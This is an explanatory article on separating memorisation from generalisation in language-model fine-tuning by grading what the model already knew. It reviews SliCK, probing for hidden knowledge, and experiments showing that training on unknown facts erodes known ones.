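# Telling memorisation from generalisation during training by what the model already knew

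## Why does training accuracy not show whether a model has memorised?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives high probability to the texts or answers in a set of examples. Developers usually measure progress by accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. When accuracy on the training examples rises, the model may be learning the required form for answers it already knew, learning a rule that also works on new cases, or storing the answers one by one. A developer who cannot tell which is happening does not know whether more training will help, do nothing, or damage abilities the model already had.

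One family of methods separates them by looking backwards. Researchers first find out which examples the model could answer before the training run, and then follow accuracy on each group of examples through the run. (To "know" an answer here means only to produce it when asked.)

### The vocabulary of training

Most language models go through two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. A single pass through the text is common (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*). Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as questions with their answers, and often goes over them many times. Each full pass is called an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights at one moment of training,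 and a researcher who keeps many checkpoints can later test the model as it was at each of those moments.

Researchers normally divide their examples into three sets. They use the training set to update the model's weights, the development set to make choices about training as it proceeds, and the test set only at the end.

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. The standard loss for language models is the negative log-likelihood, where the log-likelihood of a text is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a more readable scale. If the model gives probability P to a text of N tokens, the perplexity is P^(−1/N), so a model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. All of these measures are finer than accuracy and can change while accuracy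 stays the same.

A model overfits when further training improves its fit to the training set but worsens its performance on new examples. A common remedy is early stopping, where the researcher ends training at the checkpoint with the best score on the development set.

A plot of any of these measures against training time is a learning curve. The term can also mean a plot of performance on new data against the size of the training set, so Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, prefer to call the plot against training time a "training curve". They trace the first learning curves to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 measured only memorisation, by counting how many repetitions a person needed to recite a string of meaningless syllables perfectly.

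### What a high score leaves open

Neural networks can reach very high training accuracy on data with no pattern to learn. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) tested this by training ordinary image classifiers on images whose labels had been replaced with random ones. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures, the networks fitted the training labels perfectly whatever fraction of them was random, from none to all. On a million random labels from 1,000 categories, training accuracy still reached 95.20%.

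Networks do not necessarily store everything they can. With the original labels, the same kinds of network reach both low training error and low test error, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats as the puzzle left by the random-label result. Training accuracy is nearly the same with original and random labels, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

The same happens when language models learn facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on sets of short factual questions that differed in how much the model knew beforehand. After 50 epochs it answered all its training questions correctly, whichever set it had trained on. On new questions, it scored 43.2% after training on facts it had known unreliably and 25.8% after training on facts it had not known at all.

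### Three things called memorisation

Two questions from that dataset help clarify what memorising means. Before fine-tuning, the model reliably named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind. When asked where Benedict is, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas, but never Hubbard County, the listed answer. Suppose it gets both questions right after fine-tuning.

Lesci and colleagues adopt a causal definition of memorisation, as the effect that training on an example has on the model's ability to predict that example. By this definition, "Hubbard County" counts as memorised if the model would not have given it without training on that example, while "Ernest Holmes" does not count because the model would have given it anyway. Below, "memorisation" has this meaning unless qualified. This kind, known as counterfactual memorisation, is the hardest to measure because it requires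 a comparison with a model that never trained on the example.

Work on copyright and privacy more often uses "memorisation" to mean near-verbatim reproduction of training text. By that standard both answers count as memorised, but the standard is not very useful for two-word answers. Longer strings have the same problem. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) describe a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The phrase may well be in the training text, but "John Doe" is a common placeholder name, and a model could produce it without having been trained on that sentence. They tested sequences that the older criterion would label as memorised, using the largest OPT and Llama models in their study, and found that 55% to 90% were consistent with being merely common. The problem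 is clearly not marginal, though the percentages are rough because their test is a less compute-intensive approximation of the causal comparison (the two correlated at 0.71 on 50 examples).

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this more directly with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training corpus is public. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from the training data, the model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases. For comparable passages outside the training data, it did so about 24% as often. The model cannot have memorised those passages, so Cooper and colleagues count reproduction as evidence of memorisation only where it exceeds such a baseline. Conversely, *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn a fact without being able to reproduce any document that contains it.

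In a third sense, a model memorises when it fits an answer that nothing else in the data implies, and random labels are the clearest example. Unlike the other two senses, this one describes the data as much as the model. If nothing else in the data implies an answer, and the model did not already have it, then a correct output can hardly have come from anywhere except the example itself. We can then conclude that the model has memorised in the causal sense without training a second model.

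### Two things called generalisation

Generalisation is performance on examples that the model did not train on, and this term too covers different achievements. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand trivia questions and then tests it on others will usually see it answer many of them. The training set does not contain those answers. Fine-tuning has taught the model to give what it already knew in a new format, such as a bare name instead of a paragraph. Gekhman and colleagues interpret their test scores this way because their training and test questions do not overlap, so the model has to answer from what it knew before fine-tuning.

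A model that trains on some sums and then adds numbers it has never seen together has worked out new answers, and we need not assume it already knew them. Test accuracy rises both here and in the trivia case. In the trivia case, what the model learned in pre-training roughly limits how far accuracy can rise, whereas a rule for addition has no such limit.

### One accuracy, several histories

Suppose a training set has 1,000 questions, and the model knew the answers to 600 of them before the run and did not know the other 400. At some checkpoint, the model answers 800 correctly, so training accuracy is 80%. The three runs below would all produce this accuracy.

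| | Known examples correct (of 600) | Unknown examples correct (of 400) | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 600 (100%) | 200 (50%) | 80% |
| Run B | 500 (83%) | 300 (75%) | 80% |
| Run C | 400 (67%) | 400 (100%) | 80% |

In run A, the model still gets all the known examples right and has learned half of the unknown ones. In run B, it has learned a hundred more unknown examples but now gets a hundred known ones wrong. In run C, it has learned all the unknown examples but gets a third of the known ones wrong. If k is the share of known examples that the model gets right and u is the share of unknown ones, training accuracy is 0.6k + 0.4u. An accuracy of 80% means only that u = 2 − 1.5k, so k could be anywhere from two thirds to 1.

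Training accuracy can still give a minimum for how many answers the model learned. In our example, the model knew only 600 answers before training, so at least 200 of its 800 correct answers must be new. But we can only calculate this minimum if we first count the examples the model knew beforehand. A model that already knew 800 answers could score 80% without learning anything. With 600 known answers, the minimum is zero at any accuracy of 60% or less.

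### Three curves instead of one

Measuring accuracy separately for different groups of questions avoids the problem of averaging. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, sorted factual questions with SliCK, a method that samples the model's answers repeatedly before training. They kept only the facts that the model always got right and those it never got right, and trained on 8,000 of each. They measured accuracy on three groups at intervals during training.

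The curve for known training examples mostly tracks how well the model has learned the answer format. The model had these answers before the run, so an early rise means that it is learning how to give them. The curve for unknown training examples tracks how many new answers it has learned. These two curves are already enough to tell runs A, B and C apart.

Run A may not be as harmless as it looks. All 600 known answers are intact, but the model has trained on them in every epoch, and the repetition may be what keeps them in place. The third curve therefore tracks held-out known examples, which are facts of the same kinds that the model knew equally well at the start but never trains on. This curve rises when the new format carries over to old knowledge and falls when the model loses correct answers it used to give, which Kaplan and colleagues call factual forgetting. One of their runs ended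 with 99% accuracy on the known facts in training and 78% on the held-out ones.

A fall in the held-out curve could still come from long fine-tuning itself, rather than from the unknown facts. To distinguish these causes, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the run with those facts removed from the training set.

### The condition behind the reading

A rise in accuracy on training examples the model did not already know shows memorisation only if the model could not have inferred the answers from anything else. Kaplan and colleagues argue that their data meet this condition because the facts are sparse and isolated. Learning the capital of one state does not help with the capital of another, or with the language of a novel.

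One can check this by holding out some unknown examples as well. If their answers followed from the training data, accuracy on them would rise along with the rest. It hardly rose in the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, who had removed any person, place or thing that appeared in both training and test questions. Across five training sets with different mixtures of prior knowledge, accuracy on unknown test facts never exceeded 3.2%.

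That is close enough to zero for most purposes. Some of the remainder may be facts that the model did know and that the sorting missed, and some may be good guesses. A question about which country a town lies in has a limited number of possible answers, and the town's name is often a hint. Knowing one fact can also help with another. Gekhman and colleagues left "Where did [someone] die?" out of their test set of unfamiliar question types because the answer might draw on knowledge of where that person was born, which was among the training questions. Facts in a less carefully built dataset would be less isolated from one another.

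The condition fails outright for arithmetic. Suppose that a model has never given the right answer to 4,817 + 2,365. After training on this sum and thousands of others, it answers 7,182. The sum was an unknown example by any definition and its curve has gone up, but the model may have learned to add instead of storing the answer. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) reports a control experiment in which the answers in the training set were random, so the model could fit them only by storing them. It needed 1,000 epochs to reach 87.8% accuracy on the training set, and its accuracy on the validation set did not rise at all. The model learned real addition and multiplication far more easily.

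Testing the model on held-out unknown sums would show if it had learned a rule, because it would start to get those right too. But accuracy on held-out sums is an average over a group. If the model gets 70% of the held-out sums right and 90% of the ones it trained on, some of the training answers probably depend on memorisation, but the two percentages don't show which ones.

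## How can one tell which examples a model already knew?

Separate curves for known and unknown examples are only as accurate as the sorting of the examples. To sort them, researchers ask the model each question many times before training starts, in slightly different ways, and count how often it answers correctly. They test the model this way because they can't simply look up a fact in its weights.

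### SliCK: 170 answers to every question

Gekhman and colleagues built SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to do this for EntityQuestions, a set of short questions derived from the Wikidata database. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and has not learned to answer questions, so they put four solved examples before each question to show it the format (a 4-shot prompt). The examples always ask for the same kind of fact as the question. For instance, "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?" comes after four other people and their occupations.

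The choice of examples affects the answer, so Gekhman and colleagues drew ten different sets of four for each kind of fact and asked every question with all ten. For each prompt, they collected one answer by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and sixteen by sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, so answers can vary. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. At temperature 1, sampling uses the model's own probabilities, and as the temperature approaches 0, it becomes greedy decoding. They used 0.5 and allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step.

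Each question therefore gets 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones. P_correct is the share of answers that match the listed one, calculated separately for the greedy answers, P_correct(T = 0), and the sampled answers, P_correct(T > 0). These two values determine the grade.

| Grade | P_correct(T = 0), greedy | P_correct(T > 0), sampled | Share of EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 1 (all ten correct) | any value | 24% |
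| MaybeKnown | between 0 and 1 | any value | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | 0 | above 0 | 17% |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 36% |

For example, the listed answer to "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?" is "journalist". PaLM 2-S gave ten greedy answers, including "film director" and "actor", and none was right, which rules out the top two grades. Its sampled answers included "musician" but also "journalist", and one correct sample is enough to make the question WeaklyKnown. One correct greedy answer would have made it MaybeKnown. The question about the capital of Toledo District has that grade because the model answered Belmopan with some prompts and, correctly, Punta Gorda with others.

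Gekhman and colleagues count a fact as known if the model produces the right answer even some of the time, reasoning that the model must then have some association with the fact.

The table gives the shares that Gekhman and colleagues state, although their counts for the training questions come to 24%, 25%, 17% and 34%. The shares also vary widely between kinds of question. The model reliably knew 71% of the answers about which country something was created in, but under 5% of birthplaces, and more than half of the birthplaces were Unknown. If a researcher put all the known questions in one group and all the unknown ones in another, the groups would differ in subject as well as in prior knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by keeping the mix of subjects constant when they varied the proportion of unknown examples.

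Grading the whole dataset required more than 15 million answers, at 170 per question, and the computation this took is one reason the study covered only one model.

### Checking the labels

SliCK counts an answer as correct only if it matches the listed answer exactly, so it accepts no wrong answers but can reject a right one that is worded differently. Gekhman and colleagues inspected 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases, and 4 were more or less specific than the listed answer. Rejecting those last 10 makes the model appear to know less than it does.

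A better test of the Unknown label is whether the model can answer those questions after fine-tuning on other facts. The 3.2% ceiling mentioned above is the main evidence that the label is right. Accuracy on the other grades also followed the expected order. After training on a natural mixture of questions with early stopping, the model correctly answered 98.0% of HighlyKnown test questions, 67.6% of MaybeKnown, 14.1% of WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of Unknown. The WeaklyKnown figure is low for a group that counts as known.

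Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with P(True), a method that Saurav Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of "True". Gekhman and colleagues proposed the listed answer to each test question and labelled the question unknown if the probability fell below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 1. When the two methods labelled the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of those that P(True) had selected. The model also answered more of the questions SliCK labelled unknown when SliCK used fewer than ten prompts, presumably because one set of examples can steer the model away from an answer it would give after another set.

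"Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?" describes its comparison of SliCK with P(True) as preliminary. The test favours SliCK because it counts an "unknown" label as mistaken if the model later produces the answer, and SliCK also relies on sampling the model's answers. P(True) measures whether the model recognises an answer as correct, which may be a different ability.

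### Coarser measures

Kaplan and colleagues also vary the solved examples at random, but they keep only the HighlyKnown and Unknown questions. This makes their curves easier to interpret but, on the shares above, would discard 40% of the data. The model will also tend to do slightly worse on a retest of questions selected for a perfect record, even if it has not changed. This is regression to the mean, and it matters for reading the curves later.

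Kaplan and colleagues also adapted the method to ordinary instruction data, where facts appear within longer answers. They first used a language model to flag the training examples that contained factual knowledge, then turned these facts into short questions and graded the questions with SliCK.

For mathematics and other problems that take several steps, researchers commonly use the pass rate, the share of repeated attempts at one problem that end in the correct answer. It is similar to P_correct, but each attempt includes the working and the result is interpreted differently. A high pass rate on an arithmetic problem shows that the model can already solve it, but does not imply that it has stored the answer.

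Attempts at long problems take a lot of compute, so each problem often gets only a few, and a pass rate of zero is then weak evidence that the model can't solve the problem. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time. In a set of several thousand problems, that could put many solvable ones in the unknown group.

### How luck affects the grade

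Even 170 attempts can miss a fact. If the model gives the right answer in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that the answer never appears is 0.99^170, or about 18%. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 84%. At the 1% rate, it would take 459 attempts to reduce the chance of missing the fact to 1%.

SliCK's attempts are not independent, because seventeen answers share each prompt. If some prompts suit the question better than others, the risk of missing the fact is higher than 18%. The low temperature can also make an answer rare among the samples even when the model gives it a substantial probability. For a single token, sampling at temperature 0.5 amounts to squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the model gives the right token a probability of 10% and one wrong token 90%, the squares are 0.01 and 0.81, so the right token comes up only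 1.2% of the time.

Luck can also make an unknown fact look known. A model that guesses among 100 equally likely answers has about an 80% chance of being right at least once in 160 samples. This is a concern for questions with few plausible answers, such as those about countries or types of music. Some WeaklyKnown facts are probably lucky guesses, which would help explain why the fine-tuned model answered so few of them correctly.

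### Answers that never come out

Drawing more samples may not fix the missed facts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

They then tested whether the model could still tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Their measure, K, is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. Some scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of writing that answer, or P(True). Another uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations while the model processes the question and answer, and estimates whether the answer is correct. They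 trained the probe on separate questions so that it could not learn the test answers during training.

For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates they show include two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. By these probabilities, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K = 3/8. P(True) ranks five pairs correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly, even though "Volvo Buses" was not among the 1,000 sampled answers.

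Across the models and subjects, K was on average 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best other score. *Inside-Out* calls this difference hidden knowledge. It ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

Most importantly for SliCK, on 9% of all questions the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when the researchers added it to the candidates. That is about one in six of the questions on which every sampled answer was wrong. Under stricter conditions, including a probability below 0.01 for the true answer, the 9% fell to 7.2%.

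Some of these cases may be luck, since even a random ranking sometimes puts the right answer first, and a single mislabelled candidate can change the result. But chance seems unlikely to explain most of them, because using the probe to choose among the sampled answers also raised accuracy, from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the true answer had always been on the list.

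P(True) did badly in the comparison with SliCK but was the best of the output-based scores in every setting here. These findings are compatible because SliCK is good at predicting which answers a model will fail to produce, while P(True) picks up some answers that the model can recognise but not produce.

### Recall depends on how one asks

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap in much larger models, without access to their internal activations. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to just before the answer and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's eight responses to either task were correct. They counted it as known if the model passed four questions about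 it without the article, with two phrasings in each direction. For example, a question in one direction might be "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and in the other "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Most models also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but the reversed questions were no harder when the answers were multiple-choice.

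We cannot infer from these figures how often SliCK is wrong, because Calderon and colleagues use such a different standard for knowing a fact. If a model always answers the direct question correctly but never the reversed one, SliCK grades the direct question HighlyKnown, while Calderon and colleagues record a recall failure. They selected answers that were hard to guess, but the article's text may still help the model infer an answer it has not stored. Even so, a model clearly can reproduce many facts in one context and not in another.

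When models trained to reason did so before answering, 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled became known, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Each question needs only one fact, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps the model find what it has stored.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*. They used models in which reasoning can be switched on or off, so the stored knowledge is the same in both conditions. With up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning always increased the share of questions answered correctly at least once (pass@k), in some cases nearly doubling it.

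Part of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on its content. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a single-answer accuracy of 45.7% on a sample of EntityQuestions with reasoning off, and 55.4% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter. But filler never matched real reasoning, and too much of it made the results worse.

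The rest of the gain seems to come from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. The researchers extracted these facts from the reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. Giving the remaining facts to the same model with reasoning off recovered most of the gain. However, answers were more often wrong when the reasoning contained invented facts.

### What "unknown" can mean

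An unknown example is one that the model failed to answer in a given number of attempts, with given prompts and a given amount of room to reason. The model may still contain some of these answers in a form that the attempts did not bring out.

Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out unknown questions stayed near zero, so fine-tuning did not generally release hidden answers in their experiments. A rise in accuracy on the unknown training examples is therefore likely to be memorisation in the causal sense. It is harder to claim that the answers were completely new to the model, because training may have strengthened a weak association in some cases and created one in others. If strengthening an association takes fewer repetitions than creating one, facts the model half knew will account for a disproportionate share of the early rise.

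A more serious problem arises when training changes how the model answers. If a researcher sorts the examples by asking for answers without reasoning, then trains the model to reason first, accuracy on the "unknown" examples could rise simply because reasoning improves recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can also teach models to retrieve stored facts better. The initial sorting and the later tests should at least allow the same amount of reasoning, and testing the model on unknown examples held out of training would show any general improvement in recall.

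### Invented facts

Researchers can also make up facts to be sure that a model does not already know them. The *FictionalQA* dataset is built on 100 invented events. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a short premise for each event and expanded it into a sheet of made-up people, places and dates. It used each sheet to write 15 documents in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts, and then wrote five questions about each document. GPT-4o then tried to answer all 7,500 questions without seeing the documents. The researchers removed the questions it could answer and exact duplicates, which left 3,036.

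They trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two thirds of the events, mixed with ordinary web text, and tested it on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on the events covered in training rose from 31.9% to 45.3%. Accuracy on the events left out rose almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%, although the model had never been trained on text about them.

One question about a held-out event asks who discovered the Waterfall Whisper phenomenon. The options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". The model preferred "tie" before training and "Thomas Bright" afterwards. Only one option is a person's name, so the model could get this right by learning what kind of answer such questions have. The options were generated automatically and many of the alternatives were weak; "Western and Eastern" appeared in almost a third of the lists.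 The facts were invented, so the model could not know them, but it could still learn to guess. Training improved accuracy only about half a percentage point more for events the model had read about than for held-out events. Without the held-out events, the whole improvement might have been mistaken for learned facts.

Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts but decided against it. Examples with an invented subject and an invented answer represent only a small part of new knowledge, because a model normally knows of the person or place and lacks some detail about it. The alternative is to pair a real subject with a false answer, such as London for Barack Obama's birthplace. But the model may well know that he was born in Honolulu, and then the example contradicts an old fact instead of adding a new one.

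Kaplan and colleagues found that training on facts about invented places with city-like names damaged the model's knowledge of real cities, while training on facts about random strings of characters did almost no damage. A result from one kind of invented fact may therefore not hold for another, or for real facts that the model doesn't know.

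## What happens when known and unknown facts are trained together?

After grading the questions, Gekhman and colleagues built training sets that differed in how many of the answers PaLM 2-S already knew. For training, they randomly chose twelve of the 24 kinds of question in EntityQuestions. The twelve included questions about birthplaces, spouses, capitals and record labels. They used seven other kinds, such as who founded an organisation or wrote a book, only in a second test, to see whether any damage spread to subjects outside the training set.

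Every training set had 6,142 questions. The researchers got this number by adding up the size of the smallest grade for each of the twelve kinds of question, so that any single grade could fill a whole training set with the same mix of kinds. The main training sets combined the three known grades and varied only the share of unknown examples, from none to all.

Each run lasted 50 epochs, enough for the model to fit (answer correctly) every training question. The researchers scored the model on the development set after each epoch. The score peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, and they compared the model at this early-stopping checkpoint with the model after epoch 50.

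About a third of the 10,481 test questions were unknown to the model and stayed that way, so changes in the test score come almost entirely from the rest. Gekhman and colleagues call a wrong answer to a question the model could have answered a hallucination, whether the model has lost the fact or still holds it but no longer produces it.

### The order in which the model learns

In the run where half the examples were unknown, accuracy on the known training examples rose steeply in the first few epochs, while accuracy on the unknown ones rose much more slowly. Development accuracy peaked when the model had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After that, accuracy on the known examples could rise only a little further, while accuracy on the unknown ones kept rising to 100% and development accuracy declined. On the test set, the model scored 43.0%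 at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs.

The model learns known examples faster because it only has to learn the answer format. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to acquire new facts through fine-tuning and mostly learn to use the facts they already have. "Struggle" here means that the model learned the unknown answers slowly, since it did eventually learn them all.

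The model learned in this order in all the mixtures. At every training length, test accuracy was lower when more of the examples were unknown, and the difference was greatest after 50 epochs. The largest drop was about 14 points on the main test and 6 points on the seven reserved kinds of question. The conclusions were the same when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was ten times higher or lower.

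### Removing the unknown examples

Because all the training sets were the same size, every unknown example took the place of a known one. A model trained on many unknown examples might therefore do badly only because it had fewer useful ones. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown examples from each training set and trained the model again on the rest.

At early stopping, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. The model had learned only a few of them by then, and they had neither helped nor harmed it, so the lower early scores of these mixtures must have come from having fewer known examples. After 50 epochs, however, the full mixtures did clearly worse than the reduced ones, and the gap was proportional to the share of unknown examples.

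A smaller training set also means fewer weight updates. With 128 examples per update, a full set gives 48 updates per epoch, but a set with three quarters of its examples removed gives only 12. Accuracy might therefore have avoided the late decline on the reduced sets because the model trained less. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because accuracy also hardly declined on full-size sets without unknown examples. After 50 epochs on 6,142 HighlyKnown questions, the model was only half a point below its early-stopping score.

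### Results by grade

That run was one of several in which the model trained on a single grade. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first at early stopping and then after 50 epochs.

| Training set | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
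| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

When the model trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown questions, which it had answered correctly with all ten prompts before fine-tuning. The overall score fell by only 11.7 points because HighlyKnown questions make up less than a quarter of the test and small gains on the two lowest grades offset part of the loss. A developer who watched only the overall score would greatly underestimate how much established knowledge the model had stopped producing.

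The model could give 95.6% of its best-known facts in the new format when it had trained only on questions it could not answer and had learned few of their answers. Unknown examples can evidently teach the format too.

Training on WeaklyKnown examples did similar but milder damage, with accuracy on HighlyKnown questions falling from 95.0% to 73.5%. Unless most of these examples are lucky guesses, training on facts the model partly knows also does harm. The less well the model knew the facts beforehand, the greater the harm seems to be.

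Training on MaybeKnown examples gave higher accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones, 43.6% against 40.5% at early stopping. Most of the difference came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was almost ten points higher. Possibly the model gains little from practising answers it would have given anyway, whereas a MaybeKnown example trains it to prefer the right answer over a competing one. The natural mixture did equally well at early stopping, so including some MaybeKnown examples seems to be enough. But by the end of training the mixture had lost 1.7 points, while the MaybeKnown set had lost only 0.4, a drop that was not statistically significant.

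### A formula for the trade-off

Gekhman and colleagues also tried to express the effect as a formula. After every epoch, for every mixture, they recorded the test accuracy and the number of known and unknown examples the model had fitted so far. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sum that best matched these records:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples fitted ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples fitted ÷ all examples)

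Accuracy is in per cent, and "all examples" means the whole training set. The formula has an R² of 0.86, so it accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across the checkpoints. By this formula, if the model fits another 61 unknown examples (1% of the training set), accuracy is lower by 0.083 percentage points, or about nine test questions.

Suppose a model trains on a set of half known and half unknown examples and, at early stopping, has fitted 90% of the known ones and 10% of the unknown ones. As shares of the whole set, these are 0.45 and 0.05, and the formula gives 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8. When the model has fitted everything, both shares are 0.5 and the result is 36.4. Fitting the last known examples adds only 0.4 points, while fitting the remaining unknown ones subtracts 3.7.

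The 90% and 10% are made up for illustration. With these shares, the formula predicts roughly the right fall, 3.4 points compared with a measured 4.2, but both predicted scores are below the measured 43.0% and 38.8%. Changing the shares would not fix this, because the formula cannot give more than 40.6% for a half-and-half set, which is still below 43.0%, even if the model has fitted every known example and no unknown ones.

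For a set of only unknown examples, the formula instead overestimates final accuracy, predicting 28.6% when the measured figure was 25.8%. It predicts a drop of 7.8 points from half unknown to all unknown, but the measured drop was 13.0 points. Accuracy therefore seems to fall more steeply as the known examples run out.

On the seven held-out kinds of question, the same regression gave a gain of 3.2 for known examples and a loss of 3.0 for unknown ones, with an R² of 0.95. The effects are less than half as large, but they show that the damage extends beyond the kinds of question in the training set.

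A good fit across checkpoints does not establish that learning unknown facts causes the decline. Within a run, the model fits most of the known examples early, and after that the number of unknown examples it has fitted mainly tracks how long it has trained. The number of updates, the distance the weights have moved and the number of times the model has seen the same questions also increase with training time, and any of them could produce a similar correlation. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

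The comparison between mixtures is stronger evidence because the researchers chose the shares of unknown examples. But a set with more unknown examples also has fewer known ones, so this comparison changes two things at once. The main evidence for a causal effect comes from the runs without unknown examples.

### The 2026 reproduction

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on three open models, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They used only four kinds of question, each with at least 30% of its facts HighlyKnown: which country a place is in, capitals, the language of a work and its country of origin. The held-out set contained only HighlyKnown facts, so questions the model never knew could not make a fall in accuracy look smaller.

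In the first one or two epochs, the smallest model reached almost perfect accuracy on the known training facts, and its accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93%. Held-out accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It levelled off when the model had stopped learning them, as one would expect if learning them caused the fall.

In the control run without unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed level and ended at 95.8%. This control also accounts for regression to the mean, since both runs were tested on facts selected the same way. Removing the unknown facts halved the number of updates per epoch, so a decline could have come later in the control run, but none appeared.

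The smallest model lost about 18 points of held-out accuracy relative to the control. The two larger models ended at 85% to 86%, which Kaplan and colleagues put at 11 to 12 points below their controls. These losses are all measured against controls, so they can be compared with each other but not with the 15-point fall from the peak. The larger models therefore lost less, although three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

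Accuracy fell more on held-out MaybeKnown facts. In the smallest model, it fell from about 64% to 43% in the mixed run, compared with a fall to about 60% in the control. WeaklyKnown facts showed the opposite pattern. The model answered about 15% to 17% of them correctly at the start and about 14% after the mixed run, but only 4% to 5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. Leaving out unknown facts preserved what the model knew well, but training only on HighlyKnown facts seems to have made its weakest knowledge harder to retrieve. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the HighlyKnown-only run also did worse on WeaklyKnown questions than the natural mixture, with 9.0% against 14.1% at early stopping.

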